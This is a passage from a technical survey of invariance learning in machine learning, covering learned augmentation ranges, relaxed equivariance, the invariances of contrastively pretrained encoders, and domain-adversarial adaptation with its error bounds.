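‖(w_1μ_1, w_2μ_2, …)‖,

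so a magnitude counts only if its transformation has weight.

This reward also makes each layer select a single transformation. Suppose the data tolerate one transformation up to a magnitude of 0.25 and another up to 0.6. The reward is √(0.125² + 0.3²), or about 0.33, with equal weights, but 0.6 with all the weight on the second. The layer therefore selects the transformation that the data tolerate at the largest magnitude, and a network that needs several invariances must stack several layers. On the Mario pictures, AugNet selected rotation and learned the correct angle. On artificial waves whose class depended on their frequency, it learned the correct limit of half a hertz.

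In Rommel and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, AugNet reached 93.2% accuracy and Augerino 91.6%. AugNet probably did better partly because it could use mirroring, which is not among Augerino's transformations. A fixed set of standard augmentations reached 93.6%, about the same as AugNet. People have spent years finding good augmentations for photographs, so learned ones have little room to improve on them.

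Learning invariances is more useful for data such as brain recordings, where it is hard to tell by looking which changes matter. Rommel and colleagues classified sleep stages from these recordings and compared AugNet with five automatic searches that use validation data. With a 12-hour budget, AugNet was faster and more accurate than four of them and reached a final accuracy similar to the fifth's. It needed only one training run for a given penalty weight λ, but the researchers chose λ by trying several values. AugNet therefore widens the choice of transformations, but its results still depend on the penalty.

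### A separate range for each class

Augerino applies one range to every class, which can be a problem when some classes can be rotated further than others, such as an 8 compared with a 6. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) gave each class its own range. During training, the label determines which range to use. For an unlabeled image, the network first classifies the unaltered image, then uses the predicted class's range to generate the transformed copies for its final prediction.

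One experiment used handwritten 6s and 9s rotated by up to 45 degrees and all other digits rotated by any angle. Standard Augerino learned a single range of about 119 degrees, a compromise that is too wide for 6s and 9s. The version with separate ranges learned a narrower range for these two digits and was more accurate (97.49% against 96.90%).

The advantage did not carry over to their other experiments:

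| Data | One range (%) | Separate ranges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, full rotation except 6 and 9 | 96.90 | 97.49 |
| Digits, small rotations that differ by class | 98.55 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness varied in half the classes | 77.27 | 73.39 |
| Ten classes of CIFAR-100, unaltered | 77.6 | 72.5 |

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, the separate ranges looked sensible, with more rotation for crabs and sunflowers than for houses. Accuracy on crabs was higher at every angle, but accuracy over all ten classes was about five points lower. Mahan and colleagues suggest that a larger network and longer training could close the gap. Another possible cause is that the amount of transformation depends on the label. Strongly rotated training images are therefore more likely to belong to certain classes, and the network may learn to identify those classes by the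 rotation instead of the shape.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also tried separate augmentations for each class on ImageNet and found no significant gain. Yet training on random crops, which raised overall accuracy, lowered it for about 12% of the classes, by as much as 22 points.

### Choosing an invariance by marginal likelihood

A Bayesian method can favour invariance without a separate penalty on the range. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before training. The marginal likelihood of the training data D for a given invariance η is

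p(D | η) = ∫ p(D | w, η) p(w) dw,

the average probability that the model gives to the training labels over all weights in the prior. Ordinary training looks only for the weights that fit best. The marginal likelihood also takes account of how many other labellings the model could have fitted.

Suppose there are two classes and ten shapes, and each shape appears once upright and once rotated. A fully flexible model assigns the same prior probability to every labelling of the 20 images, so the correct labelling has probability 1/2²⁰. An invariant model allows only labellings in which both versions of a shape share a label. There are 2¹⁰ of these, so each has probability 1/2¹⁰ if they are equally likely. If the correct labels agree within every pair, the marginal likelihood of the invariant model is 1,024 times as high, even though both models can fit the data perfectly. If any pair disagrees,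 this likelihood is zero. A realistic model allows for some noise, so a single disagreement would count against the invariance without ruling it out.

The evidence comes from seeing both versions of a shape. If the ten shapes appeared only upright, both models would give the labels a probability of 1/2¹⁰, and the data would not favour either.

As Immer and colleagues recount, van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) used the marginal likelihood to learn invariances in Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic models built on kernels. In a deep network the integral runs over every weight, and nobody can compute it exactly. Immer and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation:

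log p(D | η) ≈ log p(D, w* | η) − ½ log |H / 2π|.

Here w* stands for the trained weights, and the vertical bars denote the determinant. The first term measures how well these weights fit the data and agree with the prior. The matrix H measures how sharply the fit worsens when the weights move away from w*. If the fit worsens sharply in many directions, only a small share of the possible weights fit the data, and the second term lowers the score. A suitable invariance can reduce this penalty, because averaging over transformations cancels the effect of some changes to the weights.

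The matrix H is too large to store. For a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it has a trillion entries. Immer and colleagues replace each layer's part of H with a combination of two smaller matrices, each with a million entries in this example. The program can then adjust the range by gradient ascent on the approximate marginal likelihood while it trains the weights.

They report gains of up to 8 to 10 percentage points on standard image collections, and say the method can match an ordinary network trained on up to ten times as many images. The method requires no λ for the range and gives the same preference whether angles are in degrees or radians. But the user must still supply the possible transformations and a prior, and the result depends on a good approximation. An earlier attempt that computed the marginal likelihood only for the last layer worked on small networks but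 failed on more complex data.

### Letting a constrained and an unconstrained path compete

The methods so far transform the input and leave the network's layers as they are. One can also build the symmetry into the layers and allow limited exceptions. Finzi and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, write such a layer as

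f(x) = βW_eq x + α₁W_un x + α₂b.

The matrix W_eq respects the symmetry, while the matrix W_un and the constant vector b need not. If α₁ and α₂ are zero, the layer is exactly equivariant. Suppose a layer has two inputs that swap places when the image is mirrored, and the task requires weights of 1.0 and 0.8. The constrained path (W_eq) can supply 0.9 for both, and the unconstrained path (W_un) can add 0.1 to the first and subtract 0.1 from the second. The unconstrained path could also supply both weights by itself, so Finzi and colleagues use a prior that favors the constrained path by penalizing the unconstrained weights more heavily.

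A partial exception to an invariance can give a lower error than either a full exception or none, as in the earlier regression example, where the true weight was 0.1. With 111 training examples, ignoring the sign and estimating its weight freely each added 0.01 to the expected squared error. Estimating the weight and then halving it adds only 0.005, half from the remaining bias, (0.05)², and half from the remaining variance, 0.01/4. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the true effect, which the model has to learn or the user has to guess.

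It matters that the exception is gradual. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, a preprint, studied linear models of signals with 12 points arranged in a circle. They compared models that respect all 12 shifts around the circle, only some of them, or none. If the true relation departs from the symmetry in a random direction, respecting only some shifts is never best. With ε as the size of the departure, σ² as the noise variance and d as the number of points, full symmetry is better below about

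n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε²

training examples, and no symmetry is better above it. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 this gives 3,300 examples, and their simulations put the switch at 3,357. Their proof describes one term of the error as convex when it is concave, but a concave term also puts the minimum at one of the two ends, so the conclusion holds.

In a second simulation, the relation departed from full symmetry in a patterned way, nearly respecting four of the 12 shifts. Full symmetry was best with up to about 50 examples, symmetry under only those four shifts with about 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry with about 5,000 or more. An engineer who knows how a symmetry fails can therefore benefit from keeping the part that holds.

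Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues learn a separate α for each layer. During training, their method averages a learned function over pairs of layer inputs and correct answers, then compares this with the function's average over transformed versions of the pairs. If the transformed pairs are as common as the originals, the two averages are equal and α falls to zero. Otherwise α can stay positive, up to a limit that grows with the difference between the data and a fully symmetric version of the data.

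They tested this by classifying three-dimensional shapes that were either in random poses or all in the same standard pose. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Random poses | Standard pose |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 68 | 68 |
| Relaxed on a fixed schedule during training | 72 | 67 |
| Two paths, after Finzi and colleagues | 77 | 89 |
| Learned α for each layer | 80 | 90 |

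The strict network does equally well in both columns because it cannot use the pose. In the standard pose, a network can learn what a chair looks like from one direction only, and relaxing the constraint added more than 20 points. Turning a chair does not change its label, so the labels do not explain why the networks lost the symmetry. They lost it because the training shapes were never turned, and the gain depends on new shapes having the same pose. Augerino's penalty would instead favour invariance here, even though the training shapes can be classified without it.

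Relaxation also helped with random poses, although the symmetry is exact there and the learned α values returned to about zero. The benefit must therefore have come during training. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues cite work suggesting that strict constraints make good solutions harder for gradient descent to reach. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) also relaxes the symmetry during training, by adding positional information to the inputs, and restores exact equivariance when the trained network is used. The resulting networks matched or outperformed strictly equivariant ones.

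### Whether built-in symmetry pays at large scale

The equivariant networks that Brehmer and colleagues tested outperformed non-equivariant ones at every compute budget, although the regression formula suggests that building in a symmetry helps little once examples are plentiful.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) finds that the error of networks that predict the forces between atoms falls as C^(−a), where C is the amount of computation used for training. The exponent a is larger for equivariant networks, and larger still for designs that represent rotation in more detail, so their advantage grows with scale. If a were 0.3 for one network and 0.4 for another, 100 times as much computation would cut the first network's error to 25% of its original value and the second's to 16%. The study also finds that networks without built-in equivariance need augmentation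 to avoid overfitting when they are trained repeatedly on the same data.

The two studies reached different conclusions about how to divide a larger compute budget. The study of force fields found similar exponents for network size and amount of data in equivariant and ordinary networks. Brehmer and colleagues found that the best balance between network size and training length differs between the two kinds. Comparing them at one fixed size could therefore be misleading, at least on tasks like Brehmer's.

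Results on generating molecules are less favourable to strict symmetry. Given a list of atoms and bonds, the task is to produce the three-dimensional shapes that the molecule is likely to take. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues describe an active debate over whether this requires equivariance. One unconstrained network, MCF, found a large share of the known shapes, with an average recall of 79.4%, but only 57.4% of the shapes it generated were close to a known one. An equivariant network had a similar recall of 79.5% and a precision of 74.4%. These two networks differ in more than their symmetry. A closer comparison comes from one design in three versions:

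| Version | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| Unconstrained | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| Learned relaxation | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The differences are about one point, and the relaxed version lies between the other two on both measures. Here the choice of symmetry mattered much less than the rest of the design.

In all of these tasks, physics guarantees the symmetry, so an equivariant network never loses accuracy by assuming a false one, however many training examples there are. For photographs the symmetry is usually only approximate, so a result that favours building it in for atoms may not hold for rotated photographs of cars.

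## Choosing invariances for a pretrained representation

The methods so far fit the invariance while training a system for one task. Many engineers instead start with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a representation, which someone else has trained on a large image collection. They freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its output, which is called linear probing if the classifier is linear. This takes little compute, but pretraining fixed the encoder's invariances before anyone knew the task. An encoder that ignores colour is good for sorting cars by model but bad for sorting them by colour.

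### How contrastive pretraining creates an invariance

Contrastive learning is a common way to pretrain an encoder without labels. The program makes two views of each image by applying random augmentations, such as cropping, mirroring, blurring and changes of colour. The encoder, followed by a small extra network, turns each view into a vector of length 1. Training pulls the two views of one image together and pushes views of different images apart. For a view q, the loss is

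L = −log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ))],

where k⁺ is the other view of the same image, the k⁻ are views of other images, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a photograph of a yellow flower has a similarity of 0.6 to its own grey copy and 0.5 to a photograph of another flower, and τ is 0.2. The loss is 0.47. If the encoder changes so that the yellow and grey views have a similarity of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.13. This loss therefore favours invariance without the penalty that Augerino had to add because ordinary training does not favour it. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that moving all augmented versions of an image to one point can only lower the loss, but also that a low loss does not guarantee a useful representation. If the augmented versions of different images never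 coincide, randomly swapping the images' vectors leaves the loss unchanged but may place a dog's vector among those of cats.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* that, under mild assumptions, the ideal encoder drops every feature that the augmentations change and, with enough capacity, keeps every feature that they leave unchanged. If the augmentations change colour, the encoder should therefore lose colour. Varma and Ray's classifier for dandelions and crocuses put most of its weight on colour, so such an encoder would have removed the feature it relied on most. Colour also matters for telling bird species apart.

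Real encoders fall short of this ideal, but the effect is large. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pretrained encoders with MoCo, a standard contrastive method, on 100 classes of ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier to tell which of four quarter turns an image had undergone, and it was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they added rotation to the pretraining augmentations, this accuracy fell to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognising objects fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Turning both views by the same angle, so that the loss no longer required rotation invariance, raised rotation accuracy only to 45.5%, and object accuracy fell further, to 78.1%.

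### Keeping a separate space for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues propose a method, LooC, that learns an invariance while keeping the information it would otherwise discard. When the augmentations are colour and rotation, LooC compares a view with three other views of the same image. One differs from it in both colour and angle, one only in colour, and one only in angle. Three output branches share an encoder. The first has to match the view that differs in both, so it learns to ignore both changes. The rotation-sensitive branch has to match the view with the same angle and reject the other two, and the colour-sensitive branch does the same for colour. Because all three branches use the encoder's output, the encoder has to keep information about both colour and angle.

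With rotation added in this way, the linear classifier recognised the quarter turn in 65.2% of cases and the object in 80.2%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, the joined outputs of all branches reached 45.9% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for standard MoCo. Separating the branches accounts for only 2.5 points of that gain, since MoCo with the same augmentations and equally large branches, but no separation between them, reached 43.4%.

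The improvement on flowers is also not specific to colour. With ten labelled photographs per kind, the fully invariant branch alone reached 77.6% accuracy on 102 kinds of flower, and adding the colour-sensitive branch raised this to 79.5%. But adding the rotation-sensitive branch gave 80.0%, and adding a texture-sensitive one gave 80.5%, so some of the improvement probably comes from having more features of any kind.

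Xiao and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ordinary photographs on two kinds of shifted image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pretraining | Ordinary photographs | Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds | Noise, blur and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoCo | 81.0 | 29.2 | 48.2 |
| LooC with rotation | 80.2 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| LooC with texture | 81.0 | 30.1 | 51.3 |

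The three encoders perform nearly equally on ordinary photographs, so validating on such photographs could not have shown which one to choose. Rotation helped with unusual viewpoints but hurt on corrupted images, and texture helped mainly on corrupted images.

Keeping the information available also carries a risk, because the classifier learns how to use it from its training data. Adding the texture-sensitive branch to the invariant one raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.5% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 48.0% to 44.1%. Texture is a strong cue for ImageNet classes, and the classifier learned to rely on it. The rotation-sensitive branch raised both figures, to 81.5% and 52.6%.

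The same design works for changes that no formula can produce, such as the change of seasons. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) pretrains on satellite images and learns one embedding space that ignores the season and another that retains information about it. A model that maps buildings could use the first space, and a model that maps crops could use the second.

### Spatial and appearance invariances

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, pretrained three encoders on ImageNet that differed only in their augmentations. The spatial encoder was trained with crops and mirror flips, the appearance encoder with colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the default encoder with all of these. They measured invariance by the similarity between an image's representation and that of a transformed copy, where 1 means no change. For changes of hue, the appearance encoder scored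 0.99 and the spatial encoder 0.42. For rotation, which was not used to train any of the encoders, the spatial encoder scored 0.70 and the appearance encoder 0.09. Training with an augmentation can therefore also produce invariance to related transformations that were not used in training.

They then trained linear models on the frozen features for several tasks. The flower and object columns give accuracy. The last two columns give R² for locating points on faces and joints on bodies. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

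| Encoder | Flowers | Objects (Caltech-101) | Faces (300W) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Default | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Three default encoders joined | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Default, spatial and appearance joined | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The wrong invariance can cancel the benefit of pretraining. The appearance encoder did no better than an untrained network on flowers, and the spatial encoder did worse than an untrained network on faces. Locating an eye requires information about position, which an encoder trained on crops learns to ignore.

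Colour invariance alone does not explain the flower result, because the default encoder is nearly as insensitive to hue (0.93) and still reached 0.83. The appearance encoder was also trained without crops, so its two views always had the same layout, and it could probably match them by layout without learning much about the objects.

Joining the features of all three encoders gave results close to the best on every task. This is equivalent to adding their linear kernels with equal weights, so again good results did not require learning the weights. The comparison with three joined default encoders shows that size alone does not explain the gain on faces. However, the engineer has to pretrain and run three networks.

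### Making the invariance an input

Varma and Ray wanted a descriptor with one adjustable number for its invariance. Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, built an encoder with several such numbers. It takes an image x and a list i of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each augmentation or group of augmentations. A value of 1 means the encoder should be invariant to that augmentation or group, and 0 means it should be sensitive to it.

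During pretraining, the program picks a list of zeros and ones for each batch and applies only the augmentations marked 1. The encoder learns to behave differently for different lists. If the encoder is a convolutional network, a second network produces its weights from the list. If it is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the list becomes one more element of the sequence. For a new task, the encoder stays frozen, and gradient descent on the task's labelled examples sets both the linear classifier and the list. The list can then take values between 0 and 1. Measured invariance to greyscale rose smoothly across that range, although pretraining had used only 0 and 1.

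They compared this encoder with standard MoCo on three tasks of locating points on faces or bodies and seven classification tasks. The table gives average scores (100 × R² or accuracy in per cent). The averages for the two groups of tasks were calculated from the published results.

| Encoder | Locating points | Classification | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard | 68.4 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
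| Convolutional, adjustable | 79.1 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| Transformer, standard | 72.9 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Transformer, adjustable | 80.0 | 70.9 | 73.7 |

The tasks that need position gained the most, since the standard augmentations suit them poorly. Classification on the convolutional network improved less. On the transformer it did not improve on average, perhaps because researchers had selected the standard augmentations for classification. Fine-tuning, which further trains the encoder's own weights on the new task, scored 71.5 on the convolutional network and 74.1 on the transformer in a similar time. The adjustable encoder is thus competitive with fine-tuning while changing only a few numbers.

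The learned lists made sense, with stronger invariances overall for classification tasks, especially spatial ones, and more moderate values for the other tasks. Fitting the lists to the training loss is less of a problem here than in Augerino, because a linear classifier on a frozen encoder cannot memorise every version of an image. However, each list reflects only the variation in the task's own examples.

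### Universality and label efficiency

An encoder that keeps everything for every task may require more labelled examples for each task. Shi and colleagues call an encoder universal if it is useful for many tasks, and label-efficient if a classifier for a given task needs few labelled examples. They argue that more diverse pretraining data make an encoder more universal but less label-efficient.

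The model has T tasks. Each task uses some features shared by all tasks and an equal number of private features that no other task uses, and the encoder has a limited total strength to divide among features. An encoder pretrained on one task's images gives all of that task's features full strength. If it is pretrained on an even mixture of the tasks' images, the shared features keep full strength, but each private feature shrinks to 1/√T of its size. With four tasks, private features are half their original size, so the classifier needs weights twice as large to use them, and larger weights are harder to fit reliably from a few examples. The bound on the error from m labelled examples grows from the order of √(r/m) to √(Tr/m), where r is the number of features a task uses. Keeping the same bound with four tasks would therefore take about four times as many labels. These are upper bounds,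 so fewer labels may also be enough.

The specialised encoder has the more serious limitation on other tasks. It lacks the features that are useful for those tasks but not for its own, and the resulting error remains even with unlimited labels.

To test the trade-off, they pretrained a small network on images similar to CIFAR-10 and then added house numbers, traffic signs and reduced ImageNet photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all its training labels.

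| Pretraining data | Frozen encoder, linear classifier | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| + house numbers | 85.2 | 93.4 |
| + traffic signs | 82.1 | 93.4 |
| + ImageNet | 75.6 | 92.9 |

The linear classifier lost almost 13 points, while average accuracy over all the pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell by less than one point, so the diverse encoder was still a good starting point for CIFAR-10, and the drop mattered mainly when the encoder was kept frozen.

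Shi and colleagues recover a little more by also applying the contrastive loss to the new task's images during fine-tuning, which strengthens the features that vary in those images. This raised the last figure from 92.9% to 93.7%. The choice of augmentations still matters, because this loss creates invariances as it did in pretraining.

### What a classifier on frozen features can recover

If the encoder gives two images exactly the same representation, the error floor applies no matter how many labels the engineer collects or how flexible the classifier is. If the representations differ slightly, a classifier can amplify the difference, but it needs enough examples to distinguish that difference from noise. A linear classifier also needs the difference to lie along one direction, so it cannot learn a pattern like the chessboard's, though a small neural network could.

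Augmentation usually weakens information without removing it. Ericsson and Gouk froze their encoders and used a nonlinear kernel method to predict properties of computer-generated scenes from the encoders' outputs. R² for an object's colour was 0.93 with the spatial encoder and 0.56 with the appearance encoder. R² for the spotlight's colour dropped further, from 0.91 to 0.22.

A classifier can correctly predict a property from an encoder's features even if the encoder did not preserve that property from the image. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, removed colour from photographs and trained linear classifiers to predict each object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. With one version of DINOv2, an encoder from Meta trained without labels, accuracy was 43.8% for ten colours, compared with about 14%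 for always choosing the most common colour. When they repeated the test on objects that had been recoloured before the colour was removed, the classifiers could still predict the typical colour but not the actual one. A fruit sorter built on such features might identify the colour of ripe bananas correctly but would fail on green ones.

Earlier layers may retain information that is missing from the final layer. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) found that the early layers of all eleven encoders it tested arrange colours much as people do. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images and so has to reproduce their colours, preserved this arrangement best through the later layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that most encoders represented the information needed to compare rotated objects well in early and middle layers but lost it towards the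 end. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did not lose it. An engineer whose task needs colour or pose should try the earlier layers before giving up on a frozen encoder.

### The invariances of current encoders

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained on crops, mirror flips, blur and changes of colour, but not on rotated images, and DINOv2's behaviour is consistent with this. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's frozen features to label the regions of photographs. The paper then transformed each photograph, computed the features and moved them back to their original positions. The overlap between predicted and true regions (1 is perfect) was 0.762 on unaltered photographs and 0.760 after a shift, but 0.456 after a quarter turn.

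Encoders trained on captioned images are also sensitive to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with their captions, and with the encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL. On written characters, the similarity between an image and its rotated copy fell as the rotation angle grew for all four encoders, most steeply for DINOv2.

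They also asked complete vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether rotating one picture could produce another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of the true pairs among photographs, 84.8% among sketches and 70.2% among characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85.3%, 73.2% and 55.1%. The decline from photographs to characters suggests that much of the models' apparent tolerance of rotation came from recognising familiar objects, and would not carry over to unfamiliar shapes. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may be out of date.

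Encoders can also keep information that hurts performance on a task. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found traces of the camera model and of image compression in the representations of encoders such as CLIP. These traces affect which images count as similar. If most photographs of one class come from one camera, a classifier may learn to recognize the camera instead of the class.

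### Changing an invariance with adapters and prompts

In most vision-language models, a text prompt can change how the model uses an image's representation but not the representation itself, because the encoder processes the image without the text. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) compared adding text after encoding with adding it during encoding, using a search for room and street scenes that contained a particular small object. Adding the text's vector to the image's vector after encoding improved CLIP and SigLIP by only 0.02%. Inserting small trainable layers into a frozen DINOv2, so that the text could influence the encoding, raised accuracy from 43.7% to 96.0%. These prompts selected an object, so it is unclear whether a prompt such as "ignore the colour" would work as well.

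Sometimes the representation already contains the information a task needs, but the rest of the model fails to use it. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed models two views of an object turned about its vertical axis and asked whether the turn was small, medium or large. Twelve models averaged 40.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Linear classifiers trained on the internal representations of three of the models were clearly more accurate than the models' own answers. A small decoder was then used to read the approximate angle from the frozen encoder and pass it to the model as text. This raised average accuracy over eight rotation tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points.

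If the encoder itself has the wrong invariance, one can adapt it with few new parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that under strong image augmentation, a frozen encoder scattered the members of each class, while the same encoder with LoRA grouped them again. This finding rests on a two-dimensional plot of the features, but it is consistent with the drop in linear probing accuracy under strong augmentation. For finding clouds in satellite images, *Low-Data Supervised Adaptation Outperforms Prompting for Cloud Segmentation Under Domain Shift* (2026) likewise reports better results from training on a few labelled images than from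 prompting.

Another option is to change the encoder's input and leave the encoder alone. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) searches over transformed versions of an image for the one that looks most typical to a pretrained model, then passes that version to the encoder. It would turn an upside-down photograph upright, for example. This gives encoders such as CLIP approximate invariance to changes of viewpoint and lighting without retraining, and the engineer can skip the step for tasks that depend on the angle. Unlike LoRA, it does not require labelled examples of the change, but it assumes that the typical version of an image has the same label as the original, which would be false if a 9 were turned to look like a typical 6.

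## Matching feature distributions between two domains

Adapting an encoder with LoRA requires labelled examples of the new kind of input, and turning an image to its typical position requires a known transformation. Engineers often have neither, as with the system trained on hospital coughs and then used through phones. If they have labelled hospital recordings but only unlabelled phone recordings, the problem is called unsupervised domain adaptation. The hospital recordings are the source domain and the phone recordings are the target domain.

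The methods in this section use a different sense of invariance. They train an encoder φ so that its representations (the features) have the same distribution in both domains. They compare the two collections as wholes because a phone recording has no hospital counterpart.

The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads

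target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + e*,

where e* is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single available classifier can reach. The engineer can estimate the first two terms without target labels, and training can lower both. The third term requires target labels, so the engineer has to hope that it stays small.

### How domain-adversarial training works

Domain-adversarial training adds a third network to the encoder and the classifier, a discriminator that predicts from a representation which domain it came from. Ganin and colleagues' version from 2016 goes by the name DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, describe the procedure, which repeats these steps:

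1. Take a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples, and compute their representations.
2. Adjust the discriminator to lower its loss at telling the domains apart.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower its loss on the source labels.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the classifier's loss and raise the discriminator's loss.

A weight λ sets how strongly the encoder pushes the two sets of representations to look alike. In the form given by Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, the encoder minimises

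(1 − λ) · classification loss − λ · discriminator loss, with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the source. Suppose one encoder has a classification loss of 0.20 and a discriminator loss of 0.30, while a second has losses of 0.35 and 0.69. A discriminator loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the discriminator does no better than chance at identifying the domain. The second encoder classifies worse, but it scores better on the objective once λ exceeds about 0.28.

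If the discriminator is optimal, raising its loss lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two domains' distributions of representations. When each domain supplies half the examples, this divergence is the average number of bits of information that a representation contains about its domain. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

### When the classes change in frequency

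Suppose that 50% of the hospital recordings and 90% of the phone recordings come from healthy people, and that training has made the distribution of representations identical in the two domains. Any classifier that uses these representations then labels the same share q of recordings "healthy" in both domains. Because q can differ from the true share only through errors, the error rate is at least |q − 0.5| on hospital recordings and at least |0.9 − q| on phone recordings. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 40%, so a classifier that labels every hospital recording correctly mislabels at least 40% of the phone recordings.

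The conflict arises because the true label contains information about the domain. Someone who knew only the label could guess "phone" for every healthy person and "hospital" for every sick one. With equally many recordings from each domain, this guess is right 70% of the time. If a classifier can recover the label perfectly from the features in both domains, a discriminator can also reach at least 70% accuracy, so pushing the discriminator's accuracy down to 50% has to make the classification worse.

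The same argument applies to partial matching. If the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time, the shares labelled "healthy" can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the domains, so the errors still sum to at least 20%. An engineer with a rough idea of the target's class frequencies can work out beforehand how much matching is too much. But the calculation assumes the best possible discriminator, and a weak one may reach only 60% on representations that differ much more.

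Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound. They assume two classes, labels that the input fully determines, and one classifier that receives only the representation. Let d_Y be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label frequencies in the two domains, and d_Z the same quantity for the representations. If d_Y ≥ d_Z, then

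source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

For the coughs, the divergence between the label frequencies is 0.147 bits, so d_Y is 0.383. With perfect matching, d_Z is zero, and the theorem guarantees a total error of at least 7.3%. This is much weaker than the 40% from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. The bound is still useful because it uses the same divergence that adversarial training lowers. It reaches zero when d_Z equals d_Y, which is the distance between the domains when the representation is just the true label.

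They also prove that the bound still holds when each domain has its own encoder. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later extended the bound to any number of classes.

### Perfect matching with the wrong labels

Matching feature distributions can fail even when the classes are equally frequent in both domains. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. Each class makes up half of each domain, and the rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly.

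If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of representations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But class 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier's prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two domains always sum to 100%. The theorem gives a lower bound of zero here, because the class frequencies are equal.

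A different encoder avoids the problem. It also adds 1 to every source input, but it replaces each target input x with 2 − x. The distributions again match perfectly, and class 1 now occupies the upper half in both domains, so one classifier can be correct on both. The two encoders have the same source error and the same discriminator loss, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. Labels from a second environment could distinguish them, which is one motivation for methods that use several labelled environments.

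The failure appears in the third term of Ben-David's bound, e*. The original inputs allow a single perfect classifier, so e* is 0, but the first encoder raises it to 1. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) state the general trade-off in *Robust Domain Adaptation*. If one representation supports every classifier that another does, and possibly more, its e* cannot be higher, but the distance between its domains cannot be smaller. Simplifying a representation to bring the domains together may therefore raise e*, the only term the engineer cannot measure.

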